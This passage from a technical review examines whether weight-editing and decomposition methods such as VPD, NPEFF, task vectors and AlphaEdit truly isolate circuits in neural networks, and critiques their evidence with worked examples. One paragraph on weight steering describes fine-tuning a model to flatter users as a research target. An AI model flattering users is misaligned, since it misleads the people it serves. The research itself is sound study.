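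Their cleanest removal is still of "np" and "pd" from the 12-layer model. The decomposition had 248 components, and removing those specific to one prompt left the divergence on other text below 0.01. They acknowledge that a decomposition around two memorised phrases is an easy case, and they expect removing knowledge about the world to take more work.

The choice of text also affects what counts as a component. For the same two prompts in the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 components, while the full decomposition marks 1,708 as active. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute part of the gap to merging, because the targeted method can combine two components into one if they are always active together, in the same proportions, on the chosen text. A targeted component may therefore include parts that the model uses separately on other text.

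For a fixed choice of text, the results were fairly consistent. Of the 77 components, 69 closely matched components from decompositions of the single prompts, and 32 of those seemed to serve both prompts. Full decompositions were less reproducible. When researchers ran VPD twice on the four-layer model from different random starting points, the best-matching components had average cosine similarities of only 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.51 for the directions they read, where 1 is a perfect match. This counts against treating each VPD component as a definite part of the network. Some of the mismatch is harmless, though, because a higher-rank mechanism, such as the identity matrix, can be split into components in more than one way.

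Adversarial removal also misses backup mechanisms, as the small redundancy network showed. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for them in the language models by removing each component twice, once from the full model and once from a reduced model without the catch-all and the inactive components. If removing a component barely harms the full model but clearly harms the reduced one, something in the catch-all or the inactive components was probably compensating for the loss.

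The test gives a clear result only when there is a nearly complete backup, so it works for only a small fraction of components. It showed no sign of missing mechanisms for "np" and "pd". For CSS, it showed preliminary evidence that some mechanisms were hidden in the catch-all, so erasing the CSS components the method identified might leave part of the ability in place.

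## Editing experiments: whether one direction changes one behaviour

Removing a part can stop a behaviour, but control also includes replacing it with another. Replacement is a harder test of isolation because the new behaviour has to appear in the right places and nowhere else.

### Rewriting one component by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues tried such an edit on their four-layer model. The model can complete emoticons such as ":)", ":-(" and "XD", and they wanted it to complete them all with "o" instead, to make a surprised face. Colons, semicolons and equals signs mostly occur in ordinary text, so the edit had to depend on the activations that distinguish the start of an emoticon from other uses of the same character.

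They found six components in the MLP of layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon and respond weakly or not at all elsewhere. They chose one of these, number 2359. Like every rank-one component, it reads along one direction r and writes along another direction u. They kept r and replaced u, which changes the weight matrix to

W′ = W − (u + αû)rᵀ.

û is the direction the unembedding matrix uses to score "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula removes the old component and adds one that responds to the same activations but writes "o". αû has a minus sign because component 2359 reads a negative value at emoticons, so the two negatives cancel and the score for "o" rises.

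(The captions to their figures describe adding the "o" direction to the old write direction, not replacing it. That would leave the old emoticon behaviour in place to compete with the new one.)

They measured off-target effects in two ways, both using the KL divergence between the edited and original models. The nearby measure covers the 20 tokens on each side of a place where the model needs component 2359. The global measure covers tokens on which the model doesn't need it, taken from the whole dataset.

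Nearby damage can come from two sources. The component may respond weakly to neighbouring tokens, in which case the edit slightly raises the score for "o" there too. Layer 3, which comes after the edit, may also carry the altered activations forward to later tokens. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the second source can't affect the 20 tokens before the emoticon. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that layer 3 causes some of the off-target effects. They suggest choosing a write direction that still raises the score for "o" but disturbs layer 3 as little as possible.

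### The comparison with fine-tuning

The obvious alternative to a manual edit is fine-tuning, training the model a little more on examples of the desired behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues fine-tuned the same weight matrix with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. The training rewarded "o" after the first character of an emoticon and penalised any change to the predictions on the surrounding tokens. They varied the weight of this penalty, and the strength α of the manual edit, to compare how much off-target change each method caused at a given probability of "o".

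| Training examples for LoRA | Better on nearby tokens | Better on the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA | Manual edit |
| 947 | LoRA | LoRA |

Each example has 41 tokens, so ten examples provide only 410. Unsurprisingly, a matrix trained on so little text preserves the model's outputs on that kind of text but changes them on other kinds.

We should also expect LoRA to win with 947 examples. The manual edit is a rank-one change to the matrix, which LoRA could have learned, so with enough data and successful training LoRA should do at least as well on the objective it was trained for. The comparison therefore can't show that the decomposition found the wrong component. It does show that knowing the component helped avoid damage elsewhere more than ten training examples did, but less than 947 did.

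The comparison favours LoRA in one respect, because the decomposition also supplied LoRA's training examples. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the places to train on based on where the model needs component 2359. Without the decomposition, someone would have had to find and label the emoticons another way. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that their method shows some promise where labelled data are hard to obtain or where people want to understand the edit.

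The measure of success is a more serious limitation. It averages the probability of "o" over the tokens on which component 2359 is active, so an emoticon that the component misses doesn't count as a failure, and an ordinary colon that activates it by mistake would count as a success. The experiment also didn't edit five other components that respond to the start of emoticons. The results therefore show that the edit works where the component responds, but not how many emoticons it changes. Testing the edit on a set of emoticons labelled by people would settle this.

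Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few components devoted to them, which makes this close to the best case for isolation. They also used the first interpretable editing technique they tried, so better ones may exist. They mention the possibility of combining the two approaches by training a LoRA that can only read or write along the directions of chosen components.

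### Disrupting one influence at a time

Matena and Raffel tested many more directions, but with a less ambitious aim. They moved a model's parameters along a direction found by NPEFF and checked whether the predictions changed more on the inputs associated with that direction than on others, regardless of whether the change was useful.

Their main model was SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters. Storing a direction in its full parameter space takes a lot of memory, so NPEFF works with a compressed version of 8,192 or 16,192 numbers. To change the model, they had to recover the full direction, which is possible if most of its entries are close to zero. They expected this because many parameters in large models hardly affect any given prediction.

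They also removed from each direction whatever it shared with the other directions, except those very similar to it. Then they moved the parameters by a distance of 20 and divided the average KL divergence on the direction's 16 strongest examples by the average on random examples. A ratio of 1 would mean the edit was not selective.

| How they found the directions | Film reviews | Question topics | User requests | Trivia |
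|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| NPEFF's factorisation applied to gradients | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Clustering of gradients | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| Singular value decomposition of gradients | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

To test whether the strongest examples were just easier to disturb, Matena and Raffel compared the sizes of the Fisher matrices, which measure general sensitivity to parameter changes. For NPEFF, the strongest examples were slightly less sensitive than random ones on all four tasks, so the selectivity comes from the directions. The selectivity also held in GPT-2 Medium, an older model, where NPEFF's ratios were 37.0 on film reviews and 34.4 on question topics.

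This is good evidence of partial isolation, since it covers 128 randomly chosen directions on most tasks. But the ratio doesn't measure how much an edit changes outputs on other inputs. Divergences of 0.33 and 0.02 give the same ratio, 16.5, as divergences of 3.3 and 0.2, yet outputs on other inputs barely change in the first case and change noticeably in the second.

The small differences in the table also mean little. When Matena and Raffel repeated the decomposition for user requests with five random starting points, NPEFF's ratio ranged from 9.4 to 21.6, a spread wider than the gap between NPEFF and the gradient version.

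The gradient version gives the poorer account of the model, because it misses most of the influences on answers the model didn't give, yet its edits are at least as selective on every task. Matena and Raffel explain that this version favours whatever dominates the predicted answer, and disturbing a dominant influence does more damage. Selectivity is therefore a poor measure of how well a method has explained a network.

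They also looked closely at one direction for film reviews, number 20. Its strongest examples are nearly all favourable descriptions of an actor's or director's work. When they had another language model rewrite these reviews to be negative, the direction's average strength fell from 0.192 to 0.014. Removing people's names instead lowered it to 0.094. Both results fit the description, but they could also write glowing reviews of actors and directors for which the strength was exactly zero. Someone using the description to predict which reviews an edit would change would get these wrong.

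Matena and Raffel note that their method can only disrupt behaviours, and that using it widely could remove behaviours that are rare but appropriate.

### Task vectors

Other researchers edit weights along directions that come straight from training, without claiming that the directions are circuits. The simplest such direction is a task vector. Someone fine-tunes a model on a task and subtracts the original weights from the new ones:

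τ = W_tuned − W.

Adding several task vectors to the original model can produce one model that does all the tasks, and subtracting a task vector can make the model worse at the corresponding task.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, asked what makes this possible. They give the ideal case a formal definition. Let each task t have its own set of inputs, with no input belonging to two tasks, and let αₜ be the strength of its task vector. The task vectors combine perfectly if

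f(x, W + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x, W + αₜτₜ) when x belongs to task t, and
f(x, W + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x, W) when x belongs to none of the tasks.

Only the task vector for cars may change the model's output on an image of a car, no matter how many other task vectors have been added. On an image unrelated to any of the tasks, the model must give the same output as it did before the vectors were added.

They call the property behind this weight disentanglement. It holds if one can write the edited network as a sum of functions,

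f(x, W + Σ αₜτₜ) = Σ gₜ(x, αₜτₜ) + g₀(x),

where each gₜ is zero outside its own task's inputs and g₀ is zero on the inputs of every task. The two definitions are equivalent. Neither requires the output to change in proportion to α, and neither requires the model to be good at any task.

This definition makes the isolation claim precise by specifying the inputs, the directions and the range of strengths over which it should hold. It has no requirement like recurrence, since a task vector combines everything that fine-tuning changed. It also applies only to tasks that share no inputs. It therefore doesn't cover two changes to how a model writes English, such as making it more polite and more concise, because both apply to the same prompts.

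### How well task vectors isolate

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested three sizes of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text, on eight tasks that included recognising car models, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. Adding all eight task vectors raised the smallest model's average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4% and the largest model's from 64.4% to 85.1%.

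The combined models were still less accurate than models fine-tuned on a single task. On average, the smallest kept 76.5% of the single-task accuracy, and the largest kept 88.8%. Interference probably explains much of the loss, but some may come from reducing the strength of the vectors, which the researchers did to get the best combined result.

For subtraction, they measured off-target damage on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals. They subtracted as much of a task vector as they could while keeping about 95% of the model's original ImageNet accuracy.

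| Model and edit | Accuracy on the task to forget | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, original | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| Smallest, task vector subtracted | 24.0% | 60.7% |
| Smallest, linearised version | 10.9% | 60.8% |
| Largest, original | 64.4% | 75.5% |
| Largest, task vector subtracted | 18.0% | 72.5% |
| Largest, linearised version | 7.9% | 72.5% |

The linearised version replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the original weights, so the output is exactly linear in the weight changes. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned this approximation and subtracted the resulting vector of weight changes. This lowered accuracy on the target task more than the standard version did, for the same loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

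The edits clearly target the right task, but their effects are far from perfectly isolated. We can learn little about other abilities from the ImageNet figures, and accuracy does not measure changes that leave the top answer the same. For example, if the probability a model assigns to the right label falls from 90% to 55%, its accuracy does not change.

To measure interference directly, they took pairs of tasks and compared a model that had one task vector with a model that had both:

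ξ(α₁, α₂) = share of task 1's inputs on which the two models disagree + the same share for task 2.

The error was very small near the original weights and grew when the strengths exceeded 1. The directions found by gradients have the same limit.

Task vectors work partly because of effects that the first-order approximation leaves out, so small steps can't be the whole explanation. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied the ordinary task vectors to the linearised network, the accuracy of the smallest model with all eight vectors fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. The parts of the network's response that a gradient can't describe therefore contribute a good deal to the result. But the linearised network kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy (81.9%, against 76.5%), which suggests that those same parts also cause some of the interference.

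They also repeated the experiment with networks that had random weights instead of pretrained ones. Fine-tuning the smallest network on single tasks gave an average accuracy of 48.5%. Adding the eight vectors together gave 5.5%, about the same as the 5.3% of the untrained network.

A random network has as many flat directions as a trained one, so having many of them doesn't guarantee isolated edits. Fine-tuning has to move the weights further when it starts from random values, out of the region where edits combine well, but this doesn't fully explain the failure. The linearised network failed too (27.8% on single tasks and 3.8% combined), although its output stays linear in the weights however far they move.

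Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that weight disentanglement develops during pretraining. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) adds that nobody yet understands how the pretraining data and the training algorithm influence it.

### Isolated edits without separate circuits

Even if pretraining produces directions that change one task and leave others alone, the mathematics of fine-tuning shows why we can't infer that it also produces a circuit for each task.

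In the linearised network, training on a task moves the weights along the gradients of its examples, so the task vector is a weighted sum of those gradients:

τ = Σ βᵢ ∇f(xᵢ).

Its effect on the output for some other input x is therefore

τ · ∇f(x) = Σ βᵢ (∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(x)).

The effect is zero if the gradient for every example in the task is at right angles to the gradient for x. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for this kind of separation in the smallest CLIP model. After training on satellite photographs, the linearised network used functions for that task that were much stronger on satellite photographs than on pictures of cars.

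For a single weight matrix, if h is the activations that enter it and s is the output's sensitivity to what leaves it, the dot product of two gradients is

(h · h′)(s · s′).

The product is zero if either factor is zero. Satellite photographs and pictures of cars may produce such different activations that h · h′ is close to zero, even if the network then processes both in the same way.

The earlier identity matrix copies legal text and baseball text alike. Suppose legal text produces the activations (1, 0) and baseball text produces (0, 1). Changing the matrix's top left entry from 1 to 2 doubles the signal for legal text and leaves baseball text unchanged. The edit affects only legal text at any strength, but the matrix treated both kinds of text the same way before the edit.

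So selective control requires inputs that the weights can distinguish, but not separate computations for them. This helps explain why task vectors, LoRA and other methods that don't involve identifying circuits can be so selective.

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object that weight disentanglement describes a successful edit without explaining it. Their own explanation is much closer to the circuit hypothesis. They treat each column of a weight matrix as belonging to one internal feature, and suppose that different tasks rely on different features. Fine-tuning on one task then changes only the columns for that task's features. The output on another task's inputs isn't sensitive to those columns, so the change has no first-order effect on it.

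Liu and colleagues prove that this specialisation is sufficient for disentanglement if the first-order approximation holds. It isn't necessary, because the effects of a task vector on another task's inputs can also cancel, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out for their own explanation. Isolated edits therefore don't prove that the features are separate.

They also acknowledge that perfect specialisation rarely occurs. Tasks share features in practice, and when they do, the guarantee no longer applies.

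They show, as evidence for something like specialisation, that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are nearly all at right angles to one another, which their theory predicts for features that belong to different tasks. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles. In 768 dimensions, the angle between two random directions typically differs from 90° by only about 2°. A comparison with matrices of random numbers would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

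Their practical method adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of the weight change towards being at right angles to each other, without trying to find the specialised features. They report that this consistently improves several ways of combining task vectors. If so, one can make edits more selective by shaping the weight change, without first learning which parts of the network do what.

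Weight steering applies the same arithmetic to behaviours instead of tasks. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2025) fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and another to show its opposite. They use the difference between the two sets of weights as the direction. Subtracting largely cancels what both copies learned, such as the format of the examples. But anything that differs along with the behaviour stays in the direction, whether it causes flattery or merely accompanied it in the examples.

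### Edits that keep chosen outputs fixed

Task vectors are isolated only if training happens to make them so. Another approach is to decide in advance which outputs must stay the same and allow only changes that preserve them. *AlphaEdit* (Fang and colleagues, 2024) does this when editing facts stored in a language model.

The method first collects the activations that a weight matrix W receives on a large body of knowledge that the edit should preserve. It then finds the directions in which these activations are almost zero, and makes the edit act only on the part of an input that lies in those directions. If P projects a vector onto these directions, the edit changes W to W + ΔP. For a protected activation vector k, Pk is close to zero, so the new output (W + ΔP)k is close to the original output Wk.

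For example, in two dimensions, let k₀ = (1, 0) be an activation vector to protect and k₁ = (0.6, 0.8) the one whose output we want to change by e. The smallest edit that does this is ek₁ᵀ. The restriction makes the edit depend only on the second coordinate, so it must be larger, e(0, 1.25).

| Activation vector | Change from the smallest edit | Change from the restricted edit |
|---|---|---|
| k₁, the target | e | e |
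| k₀, protected | 0.6e | 0 |
| (0, 1), not on the list | 0.8e | 1.25e |

The edit now preserves the protected output, but it changes the output for the unlisted vector more than before. The guarantee therefore covers only the inputs on the list. A model has too many possible inputs for anyone to list them all, and rare ones are the easiest to leave out.

Fang and colleagues report that models edited this way kept their general abilities through thousands of successive edits, while earlier methods badly damaged models over as many edits. There must still be a limit, because if the protected activations leave 2,000 free directions in a matrix, at most 2,000 independent edits can each have a direction that the others don't respond to. The protection is also approximate, since the directions it treats as empty usually contain a little activity. After 2,500 edits, the total error would be about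 50 times that of one edit if the errors are random, and 2,500 times if they all point the same way.

Where this method makes its edits matters for the circuit hypothesis. It finds directions that the protected knowledge doesn't use and writes the new fact there. A successful edit shows that the matrix had room for something new, but not that the old fact was ever stored in those directions.

### Directions that are flat on average

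Flat directions, along which the loss curves little, may contain more than they seem to. To test what they contain, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, estimated how sharply the loss, averaged over ordinary text, curves along different directions of a model's weight matrices. They then deleted the directions with the least curvature.

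The edit made the model much worse at reciting passages it had memorised, including ones the researchers had not targeted, so these directions did affect its behaviour. The model also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from memory. It largely kept its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant facts.

A direction can have low average curvature and still matter greatly on a few inputs. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 on one token in a million, another has a curvature of 1 on half of all tokens, and both have none on the rest. Their averages are 0.001 and 0.5. The first direction is 500 times flatter on average, although its peak curvature is 1,000 times higher. A memorised passage is likely to use directions of the first kind. General skills use the same directions on many inputs, which raises the average curvature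 of those directions.

This result supports part of the inference from flat directions to circuits. Removing some directions that are inactive on most inputs damages some abilities far more than others, which suggests that those directions hold something specific. But the experiment removed a whole band of directions at once, and recitation, arithmetic and factual recall declined together. It therefore doesn't isolate one behaviour or show that arithmetic and memorised passages have separate directions within the band.

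Average flatness does not guarantee that an edit is safe. The global measure in the emoticon experiment and accuracy on ImageNet are both averages, so an edit could destroy a memorised poem or a rarely used skill and barely affect either.

### Starting a pathway that was dormant

An edit can also be selective, strong and repeatable even if it acts on a part of the network that had no role in the original behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised this objection to activation patching in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on one input but replaces part of its activations with those from another input. If the output changes to match the second input, the replaced part seems to carry the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

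Suppose a network has two activations, d and m, and its output is m. The activation d depends on the input, but no later part of the network uses it. Changing m would change the output, but m is zero on every input. Input A gives (d, m) = (1, 0) and input B gives (−1, 0), so the output is zero for both.

| Part of A's activations replaced with B's | New (d, m) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The value of d | (−1, 0) | 0 |
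| The value of m | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

Neither activation has any effect by itself, but the diagonal direction does because it reads the difference between A and B from d and writes it into m. A researcher who tested only the diagonal would conclude that it carries information from the input to the output, although no such information flowed in the unaltered network. This resembles the earlier a·b example, where changing one weight had no effect unless the other changed too.

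Makelov, Lange and Nanda found cases like this in a real language model. They also showed that when a change to activations has this kind of effect, a rank-one change to the weights can produce it too. This could explain why people have managed to edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that Makelov, Lange and Nanda define an illusion too broadly, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet the definition. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions that Makelov, Lange and Nanda found in practice to how those three trained and evaluated their directions.

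The reply makes it harder to say how often published results are illusions, but it doesn't affect the small example above, which is simple arithmetic. Makelov, Lange and Nanda do not reject the technique altogether. They present a case where it works because earlier research had established where the information was.

The objection applies at least as strongly to parameter directions. Matena and Raffel assume that changing the parameters affects a prediction if and only if the change disrupts something the model used to make that prediction. This is false for the earlier path with a = 0 and b = 3, so some of the selective changes NPEFF produces could come from activating paths the model wasn't using. Chrisman and colleagues didn't face this doubt when they moved the weights of toy networks, because they already knew which circuits those networks had been trained to have.

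The emoticon edit falls between the two cases. It keeps the reading half of the component, which already recognised emoticons, and replaces the writing half. The edit is evidence that the component responds where Bushnaq and colleagues thought it did, but it can't confirm what the component originally wrote.

### Telling amplification from addition

It isn't always possible to tell from outputs alone whether an edit strengthened an old computation or added a new one. Suppose a network has two paths, y = b₁a₁x + b₂a₂x, where a₁ = 2, b₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 3. Only the first path contributes to the output, so y = 2x. Raising b₁ to 1.5 strengthens that path and gives y = 3x, but raising a₂ to ⅓ activates the second path and gives the same result. The two edited networks agree on every input, so testing them on new data couldn't separate them.

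Deleting each path from the original network does distinguish them, because the output becomes zero without the first path and doesn't change without the second. Researchers who claim that an edit amplifies a computation should therefore also test whether weakening the same part of the unedited network weakens the same behaviour. A backup mechanism could hide the effect, so they should repeat the test with likely backups removed. Bushnaq and colleagues' components suit this test because, unlike directions from L3D or NPEFF, they have a definite size.

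Checking whether the activations that an edit changes ever vary on ordinary text would also help. This would reveal the illusion in the example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda, where m is zero on every input. If the edited values fall within the range that normal inputs produce, and the output changes as it does on those inputs, the edit is more likely to be using an existing pathway.

A decomposition could help show whether an edit rescales a model's existing components or adds something new. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying their method to the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original. One could also measure how much of this difference, called a task vector, consists of the original model's components scaled up or down. If the four-layer model's 28 million weights were changed at random, combinations of its 9,972 components would account for only about 0.036% of the change's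 squared length. A much larger share would suggest that fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing components. A change that kept a component's read direction but altered what it wrote, as in the emoticon edit, would be partly a rescaling and partly new.

The emoticon edit also needs a control that doesn't use the decomposition. Someone could average the activations at the start of emoticons, subtract the average at other colons and semicolons, and use the result as the read direction, while still writing the same "o". If that edit were just as selective, the success would come from the model's activations distinguishing emoticons from other text, which many methods could exploit. If it did clearly more damage elsewhere, that would be evidence that component 2359 corresponds to a real division in the weights.
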